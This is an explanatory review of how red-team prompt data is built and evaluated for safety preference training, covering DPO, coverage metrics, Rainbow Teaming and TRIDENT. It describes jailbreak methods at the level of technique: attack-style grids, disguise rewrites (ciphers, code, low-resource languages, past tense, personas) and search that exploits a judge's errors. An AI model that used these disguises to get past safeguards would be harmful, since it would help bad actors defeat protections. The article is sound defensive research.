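# Targeted red-team data for under-covered areas of safety preference training

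## Safety preference data and the regions it misses

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. At that stage, it may continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as one for a soup recipe. Developers then train it further, partly to be useful and partly to decline requests that would help someone do serious harm. Much of the safety training uses *safety preference data*, which consists of prompts, each with a chosen response (the safer one) and a rejected response (the less safe one). Many of the prompts come from *red-teaming*, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave unsafely.

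Public collections of harmful prompts contain many examples of violence and ordinary crime, few of fraud or bad professional advice, and almost none in many languages. Models often fail in the areas with little data. One remedy is *targeted augmentation*, which adds examples in areas chosen because they have little data or because the model fails there. The alternative is *random augmentation*, which adds the same number of examples without choosing the areas. Random augmentation takes almost no effort to organise, so targeted augmentation has to produce better results to justify the extra work.

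### One pair, three training methods

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset of safety preferences, with 44,600 prompts, 166,800 comparisons between responses, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. In one of its illustrations, the prompt is "How can I get the most effective poisons?" One response begins "Sure, you can" and the other is "Sorry, I can't assist." An annotator judging harmlessness picks the refusal, but one judging only helpfulness may well pick the other response. Ji and colleagues therefore collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as a single overall preference.

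The "chosen" label only means that a response is safer than the alternative, so the response may still be unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had a language model label the responses in 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and found that 82.2% of the chosen ones were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, they found that 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because "rejected" there often meant less helpful. They kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. A count of prompts can therefore greatly overstate how much usable training material a dataset holds.

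*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is the simplest way to use a preference pair. It trains the model to reproduce the chosen response token by token and does not use the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from the pairs has two stages. The first uses them to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score $r$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the second stage, the language model writes its own responses to prompts and is trained to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Gaps in the pairs can harm both stages. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attack the language model and its reward model together. In the case they consider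 most serious, the language model writes something harmful and the reward model scores it highly, so further training would reinforce the harm.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective reduces to a loss on the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat{r}(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

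Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually a copy from just before DPO begins. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. The implicit reward $\hat{r}$ is positive when the model in training gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does.

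The gradient of this loss explains a good deal about which examples are worth adding. Each pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big).$$

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect on training. If the chosen response's implicit reward is 4 higher than the rejected one's, the pair's weight is 0.018. If it is 2 lower, the weight is 0.88, almost fifty times as much.

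The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so at the first step every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets the same weight of one half, including pairs where the starting model would have refused anyway. The weights separate only as training proceeds. After the model has learned from several hundred near-identical prompts about shoplifting, another such prompt will already have a wide margin and a weight near zero. DPO also does some training on pairs that the starting model would have handled safely, but this suppresses answers that the model would almost never have given.

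Kumar and colleagues estimate this before training by having the untrained model answer each prompt and measuring whether its answer is closer in meaning to the chosen or the rejected response. They count a pair as hard if the answer is closer to the rejected one. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) instead measures how much the model's preferences vary across pairs of its own sampled responses to a prompt. When the model rates all of these responses nearly equally, DPO can learn little from the prompt.

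Developers often combine these methods. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety little, DPO alone improved safety but damaged the text, and SFT followed by DPO produced responses that were both fluent and safe. How developers obtain the responses can also change which prompts stay in the dataset. The recipe in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) builds pairs from the model's own sampled answers, so that training reinforces responses natural to the model. It discards the prompts on which the model failed every time, meaning that none of the sampled answers was safe.

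### What counts as a region

A *region* is a set of similar prompts, and *coverage* is the share of defined regions for which a dataset has enough examples. Both depend on what "similar" means, which researchers define in three main ways.

The most common kind of region is a cell in a taxonomy. Someone lists harm types, perhaps crosses them with attack styles, and sorts the prompts into the resulting grid. Cells are easy to count and to explain to a policy team, but they overlap. Among the 19 categories of Ji and colleagues, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55, so a cell with no prompts may cover much of the same content as one with many.

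Safety data also misses regions defined by language, and these are usually the emptiest. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compares coverage of six harm categories in three languages and reports no self-harm data for Hausa, not even translated. But a whole language is a coarse unit, because safety can also vary with style. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to 18 models in several styles of Bengali. Prompts written like a newspaper investigation drew at least partly harmful responses 63.3% of the time, against 45.8% for casual, English-mixed chat. The researchers also searched 80,587 prompts in twelve English safety datasets for terms tied to harms in Bangladesh, such as *hundi*, an informal money-transfer network that launderers use, and found one occurrence.

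Under the last definition, a region is a neighbourhood in an embedding space. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. This definition needs no list, so it can reveal gaps that nobody thought to name. However, the Bengali result shows that a model can treat two prompts with the same meaning very differently, so closeness in an embedding space is only a rough guide to whether safety training will carry over.

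Each definition brings its own measures of thinness. With a taxonomy, the plainest is a count per cell and a threshold for "enough". A single number for the whole dataset is the entropy of the category shares,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of prompts in category $i$. It is highest when the categories are equal in size. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, sorted prompts into 100 categories of malicious intent, for which the maximum is 6.64 bits, and found six existing datasets skewed, with entropies from 5.08 to 5.56. An entropy of 5.08 bits is what a dataset would have if it spread its prompts evenly over about 34 categories and left the other 66 empty. Entropy cannot show which categories are short, and a dataset with a perfect score on 100 categories may still have nothing in the 101st.

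The natural measure in an embedding space is distance to the nearest existing example. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a new attack as one minus its similarity to the closest attack already in the pool, and keeps it only if the score is high enough. A cruder measure is distance to the centre of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) provides some evidence that this distance matters. In all twelve settings tested, a harmful behaviour instilled by fine-tuning appeared less often the further a prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts, measured in the model's internal activations. It seems likely that refusals fade with distance in much the same way, but this is an extrapolation from the results on harmful behaviour.

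A third option is to train a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained one on embeddings and got AUC scores between 0.964 and 0.998 on three standard safety benchmarks, where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. Two halves of their own training set gave only 0.503, so the benchmarks lie almost wholly outside the model's training data.

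### Thin regions and failing regions

A *thin* region has few training examples, and a *failing* region is one where the model behaves unsafely. Thin regions fail more on average, but the pattern is less consistent for individual categories. Kumar and colleagues took three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safety training others had removed, trained them with ordinary DPO on the cleaned pairs, and tested them on the three benchmarks. The models gave harmful responses 29.7% of the time in categories that each had under 5% of the training prompts, and 16.5% of the time in the rest.

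| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Child sexual abuse is among the categories with the fewest training prompts, yet the models produced no harmful responses in it. Presumably they generalised from refusals in other categories, or kept something from earlier training that the stripping did not remove. Extra examples there would not have measurably improved safety on these tests. Illegal activity has more than a quarter of the training prompts, but it also accounts for about a quarter of all harmful responses when each category is weighted by its share of the test. A team that added data only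 to the thin categories would not address those responses.

The label "illegal activity" may be too broad, covering subtopics with few examples that the taxonomy doesn't separate out. Whether an area looks under-covered would then depend partly on how finely the taxonomy divides the data. Counting examples still wouldn't be enough to find failures, because nobody would know which subtopics to check without first attacking the model.

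Failures in thinly covered regions can sometimes be reduced without more data. Kumar and colleagues also trained the models on the same pairs reordered from easy to hard, in three stages with a fresh reference model at each stage. Harmful responses in the thinly covered categories fell from 29.7% to 7.5%.

### Why averages hide a rare region

The standard measure of robustness is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the unsafe behaviour. A lower ASR is safer. A small calculation shows what an average ASR can leave out.

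Suppose a region makes up 0.1% of the source from which a team draws its prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts contains one from that region on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. To expect fifty examples, the team would have to draw 50,000 prompts. Now suppose that the trained model has an ASR of 80% in that region and 2% everywhere else. The average over the source is

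$$0.001 \times 80\% + 0.999 \times 2\% \approx 2.1\%.$$

An attacker who finds the region and stays in it succeeds 80% of the time, even though the model looks safe when prompts are drawn at random from the developer's source.

By the same arithmetic, if targeted augmentation cut the region's rate from 80% to 2%, the average would fall only from 2.08% to 2.00%. A test set of 1,000 prompts from the same source could not detect this change, because more than a third of such test sets contain no prompts from the region. A fair trial of targeted augmentation therefore has to report results for each region or let an attacker choose what to test.

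ASR also has problems of its own, which matter most when comparing results across papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that some studies give the attacker one try per harmful goal, while others give hundreds and count the attack as successful if any try works. If a single try works 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of 392 independent tries works is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. When they repeated unmodified prompts 50 times on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes answers more random, ASR reached 83%.

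The judge that decides what counts as a success also makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. For a well-trained model the second term can swamp the first. With a true rate of 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the judge reports 6.7%. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that these error rates can differ from one model to the next, in which case two equally safe models get different scores.

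The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how harm is defined. Islam and colleagues get an ASR of 53.6% across their whole benchmark when they count partial compliance, and 14.7% when they count only strictly harmful responses.

### Three baselines that papers call random

"Better than random" can mean at least three things.

One baseline is to keep collecting prompts from the same source as before. It checks whether a gain came from targeting or merely from having more data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with safety examples drawn at random from one fixed set. The attack success rate was 50.7% with 50 safety examples, 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000. Since adding untargeted examples can reduce the rate this much, comparing targeted examples with no examples shows very little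 about whether targeting helped.

A comparison with unsteered output from the same generator keeps the attacker model (the model that writes the red-team prompts) and removes only the steering. Liang and colleagues' generator builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and favors components that have worked before. When they turned off that feedback and drew components uniformly, the trained model's share of safe responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 0.88, compared with 0.95 with feedback. This isolates the value of steering toward failures, but doesn't measure the value of the taxonomy of components, which both versions share. Uniform draws from a carefully built taxonomy already cover rare combinations far better than draws from a natural source would.

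Random selection from a pool means choosing at random which existing prompts or pairs to use. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this for online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses as it trains. With the prompt pool, labelling budget and training budget fixed, the study compared random pairs with pairs picked for the model's uncertainty and for a large gap in implicit reward. Picking pairs this way brought no consistent gain over random selection and took about twenty times as long per cycle.

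That warning is real but narrower than the title suggests. Oh and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters and only one selection rule, which did not target sparsely covered regions. Their main safety-related score was a win rate from an automatic judge, and it involved no attacks. Active selection did help in one fragile case. With the small model Gemma-2B and a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered general accuracy by 9.55 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active selection did not lower it.

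Selection is also limited to the prompts already in the pool. If the pool contains no self-harm prompts in Hausa, no selection rule will find one. So if targeted and random selection perform equally well on a pool with few prompts for the gap, generating new prompts might still have worked.

### What a fair comparison needs

The curve from Pham and colleagues shows why the number of added examples has to be equal. Compute also has to be equal, or at least reported, because finding failures means attacking a model thousands of times, and a team could spend those hours on more random data. Liang and colleagues come close to this in one experiment. They took 3,000 successful prompts from each of four red-teaming methods, trained the same model on each set by the same procedure, and reported the generation time. Their own method scored 0.86 on HarmBench after 6.75 hours of generation, while the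 others scored 0.81 to 0.83 after 8.5 to 28 hours.

Their headline comparison is harder to interpret. Training on 4,000 of their own examples gave a HarmBench safety score of 0.95, against 0.88 for 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. But the two sets differ in their responses as well as their prompts. The first has safe answers written specifically for it, while Kumar and colleagues found that most "chosen" responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. Some of the gap may therefore come from cleaner pairs rather than from where the prompts fall. Isolating the effect of the prompts requires holding the *response recipe* fixed, meaning who or what writes the chosen and rejected answers and how the team filters them.

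Comparisons of safety data also need to control for the training method. Kumar and colleagues cut harmful responses on the three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9% by reordering the same pairs, a larger effect than many data interventions have. Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of the algorithm by training with two reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same pairs they use for DPO. Comparisons also need to account for variation between random draws. At 150 examples, the random baseline of Pham and colleagues had an ASR of 27.4%, give or take 3.7 points between draws, so a single draw is an unreliable baseline.

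Test prompts that resemble the training data are the least informative. When Kumar and colleagues compared five training methods on held-out pairs from their own dataset, the scores were within about three points of one another, but they differed widely on the unfamiliar benchmarks. A good test includes at least one *held-out attack family*, a type of attack kept out of training entirely, because a model can learn to recognise the surface features of an attack without learning to refuse the underlying request.

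It should also include an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker revises in response to how the trained model behaves. Three of the five attacks that Kumar and colleagues used ran a new search for weaknesses in each trained model. When Liang and colleagues reran their generator on the repaired model, the generator's success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, but the second round used the same taxonomy as the first. They say their method is not designed to stop the machine-optimised strings of characters that some attackers append to a prompt.

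The set also needs benign prompts, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, the usual test for it, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. A safety score can mislead without a measure of over-refusal. When Liang and colleagues left out the training data meant to prevent over-refusal, safety on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%.

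## Filling a grid of harm types and attack styles: Rainbow Teaming and TRIDENT

A team that can list the regions it cares about can search each one until it finds a prompt there that works. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automates this search, and many later red-teaming methods borrow from it. Its regions are the cells of a grid that crosses ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, with ten attack styles, such as role play, slang, misspelling and posing as an authority.

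The grid addresses a common weakness of automatic attackers. A program rewarded only for success tends to find one trick that works and repeat it, so its output teaches the target model the same lesson many times over. *Quality-diversity search*, a family of methods from evolutionary computing, makes each solution compete only with others of its own kind. If $d(x)$ is the cell that a prompt $x$ belongs to and $f(x)$ is how well it works, the search looks for the best prompt in every cell $z$:

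$$x^*_z = \arg\max_{x:\, d(x)=z} f(x)$$

Rainbow Teaming builds on MAP-Elites, a simple version of this search from 2015.

### One round of the search

The stored grid of prompts is the *archive*. Each cell holds one prompt, the most effective found so far for that harm and that style. A round goes like this:

1. The program draws a parent prompt at random from the archive, say one about criminal planning written as role play.
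2. It chooses a different cell to aim for, say fraud with misspellings, and favours cells whose current prompt works badly.
3. A *mutator* model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, once to change the harm and once to change the style. The program discards the result if it shares too much wording with the parent.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more unsafe, the new prompt replaces the old one. An empty cell simply takes the new prompt.

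The parent can come from anywhere in the archive because an attack that works for one harm often needs only small changes to work for another. Samvelyan and colleagues found fewer working attacks when they wrote each prompt from scratch, and also when they mutated prompts only within their own cells.

The targeting happens in step 2. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, gives each cell a fitness $F$, the probability that the response to its prompt is unsafe. To favour low-fitness cells, the search can weight the chance of drawing each cell by $e^{-F/t}$. At the study's temperature of $t = 0.1$, a cell with fitness 0.2 would be drawn about 1,100 times as often as one with fitness 0.9. This weighting fills the archive evenly, but the search spends most of its time in regions where the target model has so far resisted attacks.

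Comparing pairs of answers was more reliable than scoring them one at a time. When Rainbow Teaming used Llama Guard's score to decide which prompt to keep, the success rate was higher by Llama Guard's measure but lower by GPT-4's, because the search had exploited Llama Guard's mistakes. Scores also have a maximum, and no later prompt can replace one that has reached it.

Even a full grid can hold little variety. The categories overlap, so one strong prompt can fill many cells after light rewording. The wording check in step 3 limits this repetition, but fewer prompts succeed. For Llama 2-chat 7B, the check lowered self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording the prompts in an archive share, from 0.79 to 0.42, and the share of prompts that worked from 99% to 92%.

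These percentages describe the best prompt per cell after 2,000 rounds, so they measure how much of the grid an attacker can eventually break, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. How well the prompts transfer to other models varies a lot. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B worked 57% of the time on Llama 3 8B, counting a prompt as successful if any of four responses was a success. Prompts found against the less guarded Mistral 7B worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat. Attacks that beat a less guarded model may therefore contain almost nothing that a better-guarded model still needs to learn.

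### Training Llama 2 on the archive

To test whether the prompts were useful as training data, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, and the researchers trained the 7B model on these pairs with SFT.

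| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on 300 held-out archive prompts (GPT-4 as judge) | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts (Llama Guard as judge) | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| ASR after a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Reward-model score for safety | 0.883 | 0.897 |
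| Reward-model score for helpfulness | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The fall from 92% to 0.3% is the most striking result but also the easiest to achieve, because the 300 test prompts come from the same mutator and the same 100 cells as the training prompts. PAIR is a better test of transfer. It uses no grid, and its attacker model starts with one harmful goal and revises its prompt after each answer. But PAIR's attack success rate was only 14% before the training, and in this experiment it used the same mutator model as Rainbow Teaming, so its prompts may have resembled the training data.

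The new search, an adaptive attack, still succeeded in about 39% of cells. Fine-tuning had clearly made the model harder to attack, but a developer who looked only at the held-out prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and training would reduce the rate further, though they ran only one round.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the grid from the effect of 1,200 extra refusals, because it didn't include a second model trained on 1,200 ordinary red-team prompts with answers from the same 70B model. Pham and colleagues' results with random safety examples suggest that such a model would have improved too, but this table doesn't show by how much.

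The researchers also did not measure refusals of harmless requests. They measured helpfulness on ordinary requests, not on ones that merely look dangerous, and they attribute the small drop in that score to training only on adversarial prompts. This is a serious gap for Llama 2-chat. Adding a system prompt that stressed safety had cut the archive's ASR to 51%, but Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. A model fine-tuned only on refusals could easily develop the same problem.

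Rainbow Teaming nevertheless helped to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

### TRIDENT's route from harms to prompts

A ten-by-ten archive yields at most 100 prompts per run. Wu and colleagues wanted tens of thousands, covering harms beyond a fixed list. Their pipeline, TRIDENT, starts from 14 *intent domains* taken from Llama Guard and the industry consortium MLCommons. The domains include violent crime, defamation, false information about elections and the abuse of code interpreters.

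For each domain, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards removed writes scenarios in which the harm might occur. For each scenario, it creates a fitting persona with an occupation, a personality and a past, then creates other personas connected to that one. For example, a hacker who manipulates others might lead to a reclusive developer who builds phishing tools. Based on the idea of "six degrees of separation", enough of these links should produce personas who reach harms outside the original 14 domains. The model then writes a harmful request in each persona's voice.

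Llama Guard removes requests it classifies as safe, and a check for shared wording removes near-copies. GPT-4o mini writes the responses from a template for naming the harm, showing some sympathy and suggesting something constructive. Wu and colleagues call the resulting 26,311 request-response pairs TRIDENT-CORE.

A second dataset, TRIDENT-EDGE, disguises the same kind of request. The pipeline has six families of rewriting:

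- encoding the request in a cipher
- embedding it in code
- translating it into a language with little training data
- putting it in the past tense
- giving it to a persona
- mixing paraphrase, restructuring and misspelling

The pipeline picks one rewrite at random and keeps it only if it gets past Llama 3.1 8B. This dataset has 18,773 pairs.

TRIDENT-CORE is spread more evenly than the six older datasets across the same 100 categories of malicious intent. Its entropy is 6.21 bits, compared with 5.56 for the most even of the six, which is equivalent to about 74 evenly filled categories instead of 47. The variance in prompts per category is 557, compared with 1,258 to 2,376 in the older datasets.

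This measure favours TRIDENT somewhat, because its 100 categories subdivide the same 14 domains the pipeline starts from. But the data also look more evenly spread under a seven-category scheme from other researchers. In that scheme, the largest category makes up 28% of TRIDENT-CORE and between 32% and 86% of the older datasets. The coverage claim is therefore well supported, but these figures don't show whether the data made models safer.

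### Does even coverage explain the safety gain?

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B separately on each dataset and tested the resulting models on seven sets of harmful prompts. GPT-4o mini rated every response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages below weight the seven tests equally.

| Training data | Entropy of intents (bits) | Source of responses | Mean harm score | Mean ASR |
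|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.13 | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 5.51 | Original dataset | 3.02 | 31.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 5.25 | Original dataset | 2.49 | 18.6% |
| WildChat | 5.56 | TRIDENT's template | 2.44 | 16.6% |
| AttaQ | 5.08 | TRIDENT's template | 2.21 | 13.0% |
| AART | 5.19 | TRIDENT's template | 2.16 | 12.4% |
| WildBreak | 5.49 | TRIDENT's template | 2.17 | 10.4% |
| TRIDENT-EDGE | 6.21 (TRIDENT-CORE) | TRIDENT's template | 1.89 | 7.3% |

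The reduction in harm score relative to WildBreak, the strongest older dataset, is listed as 14.29% in the abstract and 13.89% in the introduction, but the averages fall from 2.17 to 1.89, which is a 12.9% reduction. The reduction in ASR is listed as 20% in both places, but the fall from 10.4% to 7.3% is about 30%, or 3.1 percentage points. Human ratings showed smaller drops, from 2.12 to 2.03 in harm score and from 10.0% to 7.9% in ASR.

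Dataset size cannot explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues cut every training set to 3,000 examples. The responses are less well matched, because HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF kept their own. These two datasets finished last, but their prompts may have had little to do with it, since Kumar and colleagues found many of the "chosen" responses in the SafeRLHF data unsafe. The other four datasets are a fair comparison because their responses were generated with TRIDENT's template.

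Among those four, more even coverage did not improve safety. WildChat has the highest entropy and the highest ASR. AttaQ has the lowest entropy and comes third, only slightly behind AART.

TRIDENT-CORE, which has by far the most even spread of intents, allows a more direct check. Wu and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 of its examples in a separate experiment. Three of the tests in that experiment (HarmBench, StrongReject and the Chinese-language SC-Safety) also appear in the main comparison, and the untrained model has the same scores in both. On these three tests, the model trained on TRIDENT-CORE had a mean ASR of 13.7%. The models trained on AttaQ and AART, the two least even datasets, had 8.0% and 8.3%, while WildBreak gave 7.3% and TRIDENT-EDGE 6.3%. Wu and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs for either experiment, so the exact order may not be reliable. Still,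 if even coverage of intents were driving the improvement, TRIDENT-CORE should have done well here, but it did worse than the two least even datasets.

TRIDENT-EDGE has the lowest ASR outright on three of the seven tests: XSTest rewritten in the past tense, AdvBench rewritten with personas, and a test set drawn from TRIDENT-EDGE itself. All three disguise prompts with rewriting methods from its training data. On these tests its mean ASR is 10.0%, compared with 14.3% for WildBreak and about 20% for AART and AttaQ. On the other four it averages 5.3%, compared with 7.5% for WildBreak and 6.8% for both AART and AttaQ. It ties for the lowest ASR on one of these four, and at least one older dataset has a lower ASR on each of the other three.

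Some evidence suggests that TRIDENT-EDGE also helps against attacks its pipeline did not generate, but by amounts that depend heavily on the model and the test. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with WildBreak on Gemma 7B. On StrongReject, which they class as a collection of jailbreak-enhanced prompts, the ASR was 18% after training on TRIDENT-EDGE and 49% after training on WildBreak. On JailbreakV, another collection of jailbreaks, the figures were 24% and 26%. On Mistral 7B, the StrongReject figures were 8% and 15%.

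### Three ablations and a filter

Wu and colleagues also varied each kind of diversity separately.

To test *variety of wording*, TRIDENT compared TRIDENT-CORE with two less varied sets of the same size. In one, a model had rewritten the requests in simpler words. The other contained only the requests most similar to one another. Mean ASR over seven tests was 19% with either set and 12.3% with the normal sample. The set of similar requests probably also covered fewer topics, so the rewritten set is the cleaner comparison. Its result suggests that varied wording matters even when the harmful intents stay much the same.

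The test of *variety of intents* compared a model trained only on violent and non-violent crime with one trained on all 14 domains, using requests of similar length. The first model was somewhat safer on the two crime domains and less safe on the others. This is the study's best evidence that adding examples to a sparsely covered area improves safety in that area. It also shows the drawback when the total number of examples is fixed, since using more of them for rare harms leaves fewer for common ones.

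To test *variety of attack tactics*, TRIDENT compared models trained on the same set of requests disguised in three different ways. Mean ASR was 23.9% when all the requests were in the past tense, 19.9% when all used the mixed paraphrasing method, and 10.0% when they used the assortment in TRIDENT-EDGE. Training on past-tense requests alone left the model slightly worse against personas than no training, with an ASR of 49% instead of 44%. Testing on a held-out attack family reveals this kind of narrow learning.

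In the last comparison, however, the model trained only on past-tense requests had an ASR of 12% on past-tense prompts, while the model trained on the assortment had 3%. This is odd, because if the training sets differed only in variety, the first model should have done at least as well on these prompts.

The filter in TRIDENT-EDGE may explain this. The pipeline keeps a rewrite only if it jailbreaks Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Wu and colleagues then train. The older datasets did not go through this filter, and the study describes no such filter for the two single-tactic sets. TRIDENT-EDGE's advantage could therefore come from the variety of its attacks or from selecting prompts that the target model had already failed on. The gains on Gemma and Mistral count against a purely model-specific explanation, but the filter could still contribute to them, because a prompt that jailbreaks one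 model is often a stronger attack and so useful for training others.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a much more tightly controlled test of selecting prompts by how often the model fails on them. They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak (called WildBreak in the TRIDENT study) and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew some harmful responses and at least one safe one. They trained one model on the half that had drawn harmful responses most often, and another on a random half. They paired each prompt with the same safe response in both conditions. In a second pair of runs, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers.

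| Training data | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% |

With harmless prompts in the mix, choosing the hardest attacks lowered ASR by 2.8 points and raised wrongful refusals by 19 points. On a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, it lowered ASR by 3.4 points and raised wrongful refusals by 14. The harder prompts may not improve the trade-off at all, and may only make the model more likely to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. The random half had also been filtered, since each of its prompts had succeeded against the model at least once, while more than half of the original 5,000 never had. The experiment therefore tests whether choosing the worst failures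 works better than choosing milder ones. It doesn't measure how much a filter like TRIDENT's gains by removing attacks that never work.

The refusal figures matter for TRIDENT because Wu and colleagues report no comparable ones. They use XSTest, which other researchers use to detect over-refusal, only as a source of harmful prompts, and their "helpful rate" is the share of *harmful* prompts that the model does not refuse. They found that general helpfulness rose after training, but they started with a base model that often repeated the question or wandered off topic, so practice in answering prompts on any subject would have helped. TRIDENT-EDGE consists entirely of disguised harmful requests, and Gupta and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that a model trained on it alone would also refuse harmless requests worded in similar ways.

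### Coverage, success and naturalness

Later research on quality-diversity search has made it clearer that a coverage figure means little by itself. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 625 cells by how indirect the request is and how much authority the speaker claims, and gave every search method 15,000 queries. On Llama 3 8B, MAP-Elites found failures in 370 cells and random search in 30, which is strong evidence that steering the search helps to *find* weaknesses.

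However, the number of filled cells was a poor guide to the number of failures. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 63% of the grid and found 73 failing cells, while MAP-Elites filled only 36% and found 146. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid, its highest coverage on any of the three models, but found no failures, which suggests that the model withstood a broad range of attacks. A team therefore can't use coverage alone to decide how much training data to add; it also needs the failure counts.

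The way a method assigns prompts to cells also affects its score. Rainbow Teaming gives the mutator a target cell and files the result there without checking that it fits. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead uses judge models to classify each prompt by harm and style. Its grid has 14 harms and 11 styles, or 154 cells. It trains four attacker models by reinforcement learning, each assigned a few of the styles, and rewards an attack only to the extent that it is harmful and matches the requested cell. Against Llama 3.1 8B, these attackers filled 96% of the grid, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40%. Some of that difference probably comes from prompts that missed their intended cell, an error that Rainbow Teaming does not detect.

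Wang, Xue and colleagues also report a *QD-score*, which adds up the harmfulness of the best attack in every cell, for a maximum of 154. Their method scored 102.2, compared with 80.2 for the best rival, a single attacker trained to vary the meaning of its attacks rather than to target particular cells. The rival filled only 74% of the grid, but its average per filled cell was about the same (0.70, compared with 0.69 for the new method). The whole gain therefore comes from filling more cells. The comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the additional cells would be worth training on.

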